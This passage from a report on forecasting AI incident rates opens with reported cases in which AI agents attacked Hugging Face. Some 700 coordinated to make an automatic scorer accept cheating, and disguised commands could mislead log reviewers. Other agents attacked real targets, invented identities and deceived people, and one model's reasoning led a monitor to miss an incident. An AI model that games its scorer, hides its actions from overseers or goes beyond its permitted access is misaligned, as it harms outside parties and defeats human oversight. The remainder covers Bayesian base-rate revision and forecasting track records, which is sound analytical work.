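The 13 incidents therefore came from about three separate failures: Irregular's test environment, OpenAI's research systems, and AISI's decision to leave the internet open. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reaches a similar conclusion about the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, and warns that lumping them together would lead to the wrong fixes. It also notes that none arose in ordinary commercial use. All three took place in tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of the rate of incidents per hour of normal use.

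Three failures within a few months is still notable, and in all three, agents also faced tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. OpenAI's agents first left messages in May because they couldn't reach files that their tasks required. Some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it had no legitimate solution. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude couldn't reach the fictional target and turned to real ones. The relevant measure of exposure may therefore be the number of unsolvable tasks that persistent agents attempt while they have a route to the outside world, rather than the number of hours they run. Nobody publishes the number of such tasks, but companies could reduce it quickly.

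### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

The day after OpenAI's first announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out the attack should not have surprised anyone. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find and exploit weaknesses in real software. AISI had found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days.

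A follow-up by the same author, *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, again concludes that the attack required no jump beyond what those two models had already shown. He also asked the designers of the benchmark the agents were attempting how many of its 869 tasks could be solved. They estimated 60–70%, which leaves about 260 to 350 that could not.

"Expected" here means expected by someone who had read the latest test results. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol score far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Epoch AI calls this a likely break in that trend. A forecaster who extended the 2025 trend would have been surprised by the models' test scores months before the attack. The attack confirmed that the hacking ability measured in those tests carried over to real systems, but it wasn't evidence of a second jump.

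Cotra (2026) helped investigate the incident for METR and Redwood Research, and then came to a very different view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected something much smaller.

| | What Cotra expected | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents | About 1,200 agents in contact, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Communication | Occasional stray notes | Over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week |
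| Purpose | Stealing the test's answers | Mostly learning how to make the automatic scorer accept cheating |
| Cooperation | Agents working on their own tasks | Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group |
| Concealment | No sophisticated cover-up | Disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined |

The agents didn't need the answers, because within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They then spent days trying to keep the scorer from rejecting the cheat. Their tricks for doing this could also have misled a human who read the logs. Cotra's team saw no successful attempt to alter logs after they were written, but could not rule one out after 13 July.

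Some of Cotra's surprise reflects how little OpenAI had disclosed at first. She based her expectations on the company's initial post and early news reports, and did not publish them in advance. She said that, compared with the cheating known six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is an impression, and nobody has defined the scale it uses.

Other evidence supports her main point, though. None of the 44 cases on METR's list involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four cases. AISI, working separately and mostly with a different company's model, saw agents invent false identities, deceive real people and offer to collaborate with other agents, to an extent that it "did not anticipate". Two organisations saw coordination and deception within a month of each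 other, which is better evidence of a change than nine break-ins through one open connection.

The two readings also rest on different information. Epoch AI published five weeks before the investigators' report and wrote mainly about the models' ability, treating their choice to attack as a separate and very important matter. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the hack was new, but it was written in early August, when the public knew almost nothing about the scale or the concealment.

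### On trend in ability, off trend in behaviour

Both readings can be right because a break-in depends on more than ability:

expected break-ins = opportunities × chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

Hacking benchmarks measure only the last factor. They instruct the model to attack, so they don't measure how often it would attack a real company without being asked. Suppose an older model would succeed in 60% of attempts but tries only once in 100,000 opportunities, which gives 6 break-ins per million opportunities. A newer model succeeds in 90% of attempts, exactly as the trend predicted, but tries once in 1,000 opportunities, which gives 900 break-ins per million. Greater ability accounts for a factor of 1.5 in that 150-fold increase, and more frequent attempts account for a factor of 100.

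However, an existing tendency can look new when models become more capable, because a weak model that tries to cheat and fails leaves little to report. METR's collection of more than 100 cheating solutions shows that agents were cheating well before July.

Coordination can also appear abruptly when more agents run side by side. If one agent in 1,000 would start a message board, a group of 10 has a 1% chance of containing such an agent, while a group of 1,200 has a 70% chance. The shift from isolated cheating to a joint campaign might therefore be due more to the number of agents and a shared channel than to a change in each agent. Even then, companies that run thousands of agents at once would have a higher base rate of coordination.

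Anthropic's later experiments provide some evidence that inclinations do differ between models of similar ability. The company built a simulated version of its most serious incident and ran several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If behaviour depended only on ability, the newer models should have taken such actions more often. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

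These experiments also changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents. In July the company called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It was encouraged that its most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts many times, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The model that stopped had probably done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A database that sorted these incidents by cause would have put them in different categories in August and September.

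The share of incidents detected can also depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If future models' reasoning is more convincing, detected incidents could fall while actual incidents rise.

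## How to revise a base rate after a surprise

Suppose a record shows six incidents in 12 months, then three in month 13, with no change in exposure or reporting. The forecast for month 14 could be anywhere from 0.5 incidents, if the forecaster ignores month 13, to 3.0, if the forecaster uses only month 13.

### Pooling all the data

If the rate has not changed, all 13 months are equally informative, and the natural estimate is nine incidents divided by 13 months, or about 0.7 a month. The gamma-Poisson update gives the same answer and shows how uncertain it is. It describes the forecaster's beliefs about the rate λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

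λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The probability of k incidents in t months is proportional to λ^k × e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is

(a + k) / (b + t)

so a works like a number of incidents already seen, and b like a number of months already watched. A forecaster who starts with both near zero has a = 6 and b = 12 after the first year, for a mean of 0.5 and a 90% interval of 0.22 to 0.88. After month 13 the mean is 0.69 and the interval is 0.36 to 1.11. Starting from a = b = 1 would give 0.71, so the starting values hardly matter here.

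Because the first interval is wide, three incidents are a little less surprising than they seemed. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of three or more in a month from 1.4% to 1.9%.

If exposure has changed, t should measure use instead of time. If people used agents three times as much in month 13 as in a normal month, that month counts as three normal months, and the pooled estimate is 9/15, or 0.6 incidents per normal month of use.

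Pooling data from before and after a regime change gives a poor estimate of the new rate. Six months after a rise from 0.5 to 2.5 incidents a month, the pooled estimate would typically be about 1.2, less than half the true rate.

### How far back to look

The opposite approach uses only month 13, which gives an estimate of 3.0 incidents a month. Its 90% interval, 0.8 to 6.3, is too wide to be much use. The estimate is also biased upward if the forecaster singled out the month because it was busy. Months with three or more incidents average 3.1 even when the true rate is still 0.5.

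Old data are therefore biased after a change, and recent data are noisy. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that forecasters often do best by keeping some data from before a break, even when they know that it happened. It measures accuracy by mean squared error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose the rate in the invented record rose from 0.5 to 1.0 at a known date after the first year.

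| Months since the rate doubled | Mean squared error, all data | Mean squared error, only data since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the first seven months after the change, a forecaster would do better to pool all the data than to use only the new data, even knowing that most of it came from the old regime. At eight months the two methods are equally accurate. A window that includes only some of the old data can beat both. Four months after the change, the best window also includes the four months before it and has an error of 0.156. After a fivefold rise, however, using only the new data is more accurate than pooling from the first month.

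Pesaran and Timmermann prove that data from before a break should get more weight when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, and when the data became noisier at the break. A rise in a Poisson rate always meets the last condition, because the variance rises with the mean.

Applying this is harder because forecasters rarely know the size or date of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated several kinds of break 5,000 times each and found that the best method depended on the break's size. Estimating the date and relying mainly on later data usually helped when the break was large. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, without dating the break, did better. Their formula for the ideal window generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data because it relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size. Even for large breaks at observation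 75 of 100, the estimated date was 62 on average.

If the first six incidents in the invented record came every second month, ending with month 12, averaging the rate over all 13 possible windows gives about 1.2 incidents a month. This method doesn't require a prior probability of a change and has no way to include one. A forecaster who knows that a company released a much more capable agent on the first day of month 13 would therefore get the same 1.2 as one who knows there was no such release.

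### Weighing two regimes

A mixture can use that knowledge. The forecaster assigns a probability to each regime, updates it on the new data and averages the two rates. If the rate has risen by a factor of s, the Bayes factor for the rise is

s^k × e^(−(s − 1)m)

where k is the number of incidents and m the number expected at the old rate. For a fivefold rise, three incidents in month 13 give 125 × e^(−2), or about 17. With a 5% prior probability that the rise happened just before month 13, the odds go from 1 to 19 to about 0.89 to 1, a probability of 47%. The expected rate is then

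0.47 × 2.5 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 a month

which is about twice the pooled estimate. If the only rise under consideration is a doubling, the Bayes factor is about 4.9, the probability is 20% and the expected rate is only 0.6.

| Prior probability of a rise | Doubling | Fivefold rise | Tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5%, rate 0.52 | 15%, rate 0.79 | 10%, rate 0.95 |
| 5% | 20%, rate 0.60 | 47%, rate 1.44 | 37%, rate 2.16 |
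| 20% | 55%, rate 0.77 | 81%, rate 2.12 | 74%, rate 3.81 |

Each cell gives the probability of the rise after month 13 and the expected rate per month. The same three incidents support forecasts from 0.52 to 3.81 a month, so the forecast depends more on the assumptions than on the data. A tenfold rise is less probable than a fivefold one, because it would produce five incidents on average and only three happened, but it raises the expected rate more. A forecaster who is unsure of the size of the rise can split the prior across several sizes. With 2% on a doubling, 2% on a fivefold rise and 1% on a tenfold one, the probability that the rate rose is 37% and the expected rate is 1.3 a month.

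These figures assume the old rate is exactly 0.5. Allowing for the uncertainty in one year of data cuts the Bayes factor for a fivefold rise from 17 to 11, and the probability from 47% to 37%. The expected rate hardly changes, because the estimate of the old rate also goes up.

Neither regime has a rate of 1.4 incidents a month; that is the average across the two. The mixture gives a 36% chance of no incidents in month 14 and a 22% chance of three or more, compared with 24% and 18% for a single Poisson process at 1.4 a month. Anyone staffing an emergency team should plan with the mixture, since very quiet and very busy months are both more likely than the average implies.

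Month 14 will then lower the probability of a fivefold rise from 47% to 11% if there are no incidents and to 38% if there is one, or raise it to 75% if there are two and 94% if there are three. Quiet months are evidence too, and a forecaster who updates only on alarming months will end up believing in a change even if there was none.

### When the incidents are not independent

The factor of 17 is correct only if the three incidents were independent. If all three came from one flaw, the month had one independent event, and the Bayes factor is 5 × e^(−2), or about 0.7. That is slight evidence against a fivefold rise, and the probability falls from 5% to 3%. If two of the three share a cause, the probability rises to 15%. For a fair comparison, the forecaster also has to count incidents with a shared cause as one event in the old record.

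The evidence for a rise in the base rate is also weaker when incidents set off others. In the Hawkes process described earlier, where each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more within days, the Bayes factor for a fivefold rise is 4.5 and the probability of that rise is 19%.

A change in exposure can reverse the conclusion. If use tripled in month 13, the expected number of incidents is 1.5 at the old hazard and 7.5 at five times that hazard. Observing three incidents gives a Bayes factor of 0.3, which is evidence against a fivefold rise in the hazard per hour of use.

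### Updating every month

The two-regime mixture allows for only one date and one size of change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removes both restrictions. Its method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change, and updates all of them with each new observation. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently published the same idea in 2007.

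For monthly incident counts, one round of the calculation works like this:

1. Take the current probability of each run length.
2. Move a fixed share H of the total to "the rate has just changed". H is the hazard, the chance of a change in any one month. If regimes last 20 months on average, H is 5%.
3. For each run length, calculate how probable the new count was, using only the data since that change. For a change that has just happened there are no data yet, so use a prior for what new regimes look like.
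4. Multiply each probability by the result of step 3, then rescale them all to add up to 1.
5. Add the new count to each run's data, and average the runs' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the weight of a continuing run of r months becomes

weight(r) × (1 − H) × P(new count | the last r months)

and the weight of a new run is H × P(new count | no data yet). With a gamma prior, each run needs only two numbers, a and b, so a spreadsheet can do the whole calculation. The list of runs grows by one each month, but Adams and MacKay suggest discarding those with negligible probability.

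We set H = 5%, use a gamma prior with a = b = 1 for new regimes, and assume for simplicity that the first year was a single regime.

| | After three incidents in month 13 | After three more in month 14 | After none in month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old regime continues | 83% | 47% | 88% |
| The rate changed before month 13 | 17% | 47% | 7% |
| The rate changed before month 14 | – | 6% | 5% |
| Forecast for the following month | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

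The forecast rises moderately after one bad month, then keeps rising if the next month is also bad and falls back if it is quiet, as it should. The probability of a change after month 13 is only 17%, compared with 47% in the mixture, although both start from 5%. In the mixture, a change meant a rise to 2.5 incidents a month, which fits three incidents well. The gamma prior covers all rates and puts 39% of its probability on rates below 0.5, so its Bayes factor is only 4. Forecasters who can't say how large a change would be will therefore take longer to detect one.

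Adams and MacKay tried the method on British coal mine explosions between 1851 and 1962 that killed at least ten men. They used the same gamma prior, with the week as the unit, and assumed that regimes last 1,000 weeks on average. That prior has a mean of one explosion a week, far above the real rate, so the method needs extra data to detect a new, quieter regime. The prior for new regimes is therefore worth choosing as carefully as the hazard.

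The standard method also has no category for a one-off burst. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends it to data with outliers. This would suit AI incidents, because a single fault can produce several reports and then disappear. Suppose the two-regime mixture also allows a one-off burst, which has the same 5% prior probability as a fivefold rise and predicts the same count for month 13. That month's count is then equally strong evidence for both, so each ends up with a probability of 33%, and the expected rate for month 14 is 1.15 instead of 1.4.

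### How often technological trends jump

A 5% chance of a change each month is a strong assumption, because it implies a 46% chance of at least one change in a year. One way to check it is to count how often comparable trends have broken in the past.

The research group AI Impacts tried this for technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining two a year, a new value of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group called a jump of at least 100 years "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

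By its last major update in 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years' progress or more, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons, caused all the large, robust jumps. Some of these events affected more than one trend. The flight, for example, broke records for both passengers and military payloads.

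The share of 12 in 38, or 32%, is not a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the group started with about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped and kept those with usable data. It describes the resulting sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards jumps and treats the frequency of jumps in it as a loose upper bound.

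The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth followed a hyperbola, which fitted the history of warships better.

The study includes two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. That threshold is far too coarse for the present debate. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, which it beat by 5.8 AECI points. A ten-year jump would have required 136. The study is therefore relevant to the chance of an enormous leap but is little help in estimating the chance that the growth rate has doubled.

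### Whether a jump signals faster progress

Of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 15 had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that somebody who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, fit the pattern. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The ship *Great Eastern* doesn't fit, because by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

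A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know the chance that the growth rate has changed. The figure of 14 in 15 is instead the chance of a jump when the growth rate changes. The study found 88 jumps of at least ten years. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends coincided with a new growth rate, the share would be 14 of 88, or 16%. The true share could be much higher, but the published summary doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

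Sparse data can also create the pattern. Suppose a measure gains one unit a year, then speeds up to ten, and the next record comes five years later. The new value is 50 units higher, which counts as a 45-year jump even though progress never jumped. AI records arrive every few months, so this is less of a problem for the ECI.

### Eras in training compute

The computing power used to train AI models provides a longer record from within the field. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 important systems going back to 1952 and divides them into three eras.

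| Era | Models used | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, from late 2015 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The break around 2010 is clear. The intervals for the doubling times before and after it don't overlap, and starting the second era in 2012 instead barely changes its doubling time. The third era is much less certain. It consists of models that used 10 to 100 times as much computing power as others of their time, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues first chose these models by intuition and then found a statistical threshold that matched their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

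Estimates from short windows can differ widely. One analysis of 2012–2018, based on 15 systems, found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while another, of 2018–2020, found more than two years. A forecaster who relied on the newest data would have switched from expecting explosive growth to expecting near-stagnation. Sevilla and colleagues, who reviewed both analyses, attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend to two groups of models.

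In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with about three times as much data. For all notable models since 2010, no curve with a break fit reliably better than steady growth of 4.1 times a year. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, growth slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. The 4.2 figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, and including them lowers it to 3.3. The number of breaks since 2010 is therefore zero or one, depending on which models count.

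Extrapolating the long trend has produced useful forecasts. In data from before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, training compute grew by an estimated factor of 3.2 a year for all notable models and 6.9 a year for the largest. Extending those rates from GPT-3 to December 2023 gives between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model at that date, Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

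Newer data show no lasting break. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at 4 to 6. Individual companies have been less regular. Each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 reversed the trend in 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

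Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up in 2024 while training compute kept growing at its usual pace, so steady growth in compute doesn't guarantee steady growth in ability.

### From past breaks to a prior

We can turn these histories into rough priors for the invented record. For the table's last column, we make the generous assumption that every break is a fivefold rise in incidents.

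| Source of the prior | Chance of a break in a year | Chance in a given month | Probability after three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, large robust jumps per year | 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| Training compute, one clear break since 1952 | 1.4% | 0.11% | 2% |
| Training compute, with two disputed breaks added | 4% | 0.34% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, large robust jumps per new data point | 6% | 0.5% | 8% |
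| The 5% a month used above | 46% | 5% | 47% |

The two AI Impacts rows come from the same study but use different units, new data points and calendar years. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. The ECI had about four record-setting models a year up to the end of 2025, so multiplying the two gives about 6% a year. Counting by calendar year gives 0.1%. Many of the historical trends went decades or centuries between records, so neither unit is obviously right for a field that sets several records a year.

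None of these figures describes incident rates, which probably change more often than the performance of a mature technology. AI agents are new, and companies keep changing how they use them. Still, the table suggests 5% is too high for an ordinary month, so a forecaster who starts at 5% needs a specific reason to think this month was different.

### When a mechanism outweighs the record

Knowing how something works can be a reason to depart from the base rate. In the thousand years before 1945, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose about fourfold. The first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful as the best earlier explosives. A base rate of one large jump per thousand years would have been useless to a physicist who knew about chain reactions and the Manhattan Project.

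Intercontinental missiles are a better example, because someone watching the trends could have predicted the jump. Grace points out that an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record had reached 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes. Once they could cross the ocean, the speed record had to jump, even if rockets had improved smoothly.

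The same kind of reasoning predicts that growth in training compute will eventually slow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If the world's total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the compute used in the largest training run grows 5-fold, that run's share of capacity doubles every year. Starting from an illustrative 5%, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world in a little over four years. Longer training runs could postpone the limit, and Epoch AI expects the trend to last until 2030, but sixteen years of steady growth are not evidence that training compute can keep growing beyond what the supply of chips allows.

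Theories can also give false reassurance. In the 1980s physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at around that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics, and by 1988 related materials had reached about 125 kelvin. A forecaster should therefore assign some probability to the theory being wrong, which sets a floor on the chance of a surprise.

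A forecaster who knows what causes a type of AI incident can need much less statistical evidence to revise its base rate. For example, a forecaster who knows that a company is about to run ten times as many agents with the same safeguards, or that an operator has closed the faulty connection behind a cluster of incidents, can revise the expected count without waiting for more months of data.

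## How forecasters have reacted to surprises

Bayes' rule gives how much to change a probability estimate after a surprise. Psychologists have measured how much people actually change their estimates, and AI forecasters have published enough dated predictions to compare with what happened.

### Two urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked 40 people at the University of Chicago to detect a change whose properties they knew exactly. A computer started by drawing from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each of ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

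The researchers varied how reliable the signal was and how often switches happened. The urns were split 60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, so a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely after the switch as before it. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The screen showed both figures throughout, so there was one correct response to each ball.

Participants took these figures into account, but far too little. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the median answers to find the values people behaved as if they were using.

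| | True value | Value people in effect used |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from one blue ball (Bayes factor) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.6 |
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |

People tend to overreact when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and to underreact when signals are precise and changes are common. Massey and Wu attribute this to "system neglect", in which people focus on the signal and neglect the system that produced it.

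A second experiment used sequences for which the correct answer was the same in very different systems. For example, the probability of a switch is 41% after three red balls and then three blue ones from 60:40 urns with a 5% chance of switching. It is also 41% after red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80:20 urns with a 15% chance. Participants gave higher probabilities for sequences like the first, which looked like a change but came from a system where change was unlikely. Random error in the answers can't explain that difference.

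This pattern describes how reactions differ between conditions, not whether people react too much or too little overall. In the first experiment, people adjusted their probability estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. In a third, where they had to predict the colour of the next ball, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. When they first bet on blue, the true chance of a switch averaged 11% in the noisiest, most stable condition and 90% in the most precise, least stable one. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a number in small steps, while a choice forces them to change their answer completely. If so, the same evidence could lead to published probabilities that change too slowly and decisions that are made too quickly.

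Later studies found similar results. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had people forecast from time series and found that they overreacted to errors in stable settings and underreacted in unstable ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports both errors in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. It proposes that people know which way to revise their beliefs but not how far, so their responses vary less than the strength of the evidence does.

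A run of errors in one direction doesn't prove a bias, though. Suppose balls are drawn from an urn that is 75% red, with a 5% chance before each draw of a permanent switch to one that is 75% blue. After a long run of red balls, the correct probability that the switch has happened is about 3%. One blue ball raises it to 20%, two to 48% and three to 75%. If the switch came just before the first blue ball, a perfect reasoner would still have favoured the wrong urn after both the first and the second. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, deals with the same problem in economics.

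### Forecasts that were too slow

AI capability since 2024 looks like an unstable system with fairly precise signals. The trend has changed slope at least once in a few years, and a year's progress is several times the error on a typical score. System neglect would therefore lead forecasters to underreact.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026). By then METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She didn't take the estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But she noted that the model had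 solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

Most of that revision follows from the higher starting point. From 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives about 35 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months, the trend since 2024, gives about 80. Only the increase from 80 to 100 hours requires a faster trend or a model that is better than its score.

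Cotra's January forecast was also low given what was already known, though by less than the gap between 24 and 100 hours suggests. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time leads to about 18 hours and a four-month doubling time to about 48, which is above her 80th percentile. Epoch AI's capability index up to December 2025 favoured a bend over a straight line by a Bayes factor of 5.7, enough to raise a 50% probability to 85%. But METR's series had sped up by only 40%, which would give about 30 hours.

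She did not change every forecast. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and other forecasters had told her it seemed high. After Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how such a figure can arise. The post responds to a report in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview that AI had made staff about four times as productive. Its rough model is

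speed-up of overall progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

where L is how many times faster employees would have to work, without AI, to get as much done. The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up. The post's own guess was L = 1.55, which gives 1.18, within Greenblatt's range. A true fourfold increase would give about 1.75.

Many forecasters expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) made some of the slowest forecasts, AI experts did better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium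 Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one because he couldn't tell which would continue.

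A forecast midway between two trends is reasonable when both are equally likely, even though it will miss if either one holds. It becomes a mistake if the forecaster stays in the middle as evidence for one trend accumulates, and Todd says he had corrected this by the end of 2025. Misses on many benchmarks also aren't independent. If a single faster trend raised all the scores, the misses all came from one error, which was betting on the old trend.

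### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, pushed his timeline back to around 2030 (TechCentral.ie, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI*, 2026). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his dates earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed them. Other experts were also saying in November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

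| Revision | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| AI Futures, August | The same | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Slightly earlier |
| AI Futures, November | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Even odds before 2029, from its most bullish author | Likely in 2027, from all its authors |

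The milestones differ, so the rows don't form one series. AI Futures' November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the November change. They took it to imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model, and they had written in the August post that they felt "somewhat more confident".

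One of their new estimates uses only the simulated histories in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November, and it puts the median date for the AI researcher at February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date. But conditioning on 1.7 treats the number as known, while METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. If METR's finding is five times as probable when the true figure is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, a 4% prior probability that the figure is at least 1.7 rises to only 17%. Reaching 80% would take a Bayes factor of 96 instead of 5.

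Lifland and colleagues may never have fully believed the 4%, since it came from a model and they also use judgement. They also used simple extrapolations, several of which ignore any further speed-up from automation, and these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations support a large revision even if the 1.7 is inexact, though some use staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Forecasters who read the same report will tend to move together, so each revision is not necessarily new evidence.

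### Claims that progress had stalled

Forecasters have also made the opposite error. In November 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than expected, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of data) had plateaued. Some commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling. In December, OpenAI announced o3, its second generation of reasoning models. Reasoning models then improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's index. The commentators were partly right about models that relied on pre-training alone, but wrong about AI as a whole because a second source of progress had appeared.

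The claim resurfaced in August 2025, when critics such as Gary Marcus called GPT-5 a disappointment. The frontier then kept rising at about 15 points a year, as it had the year before. Frequent releases make steady progress look unimpressive, because at that rate a model released four months after the previous record should be only 5 points better.

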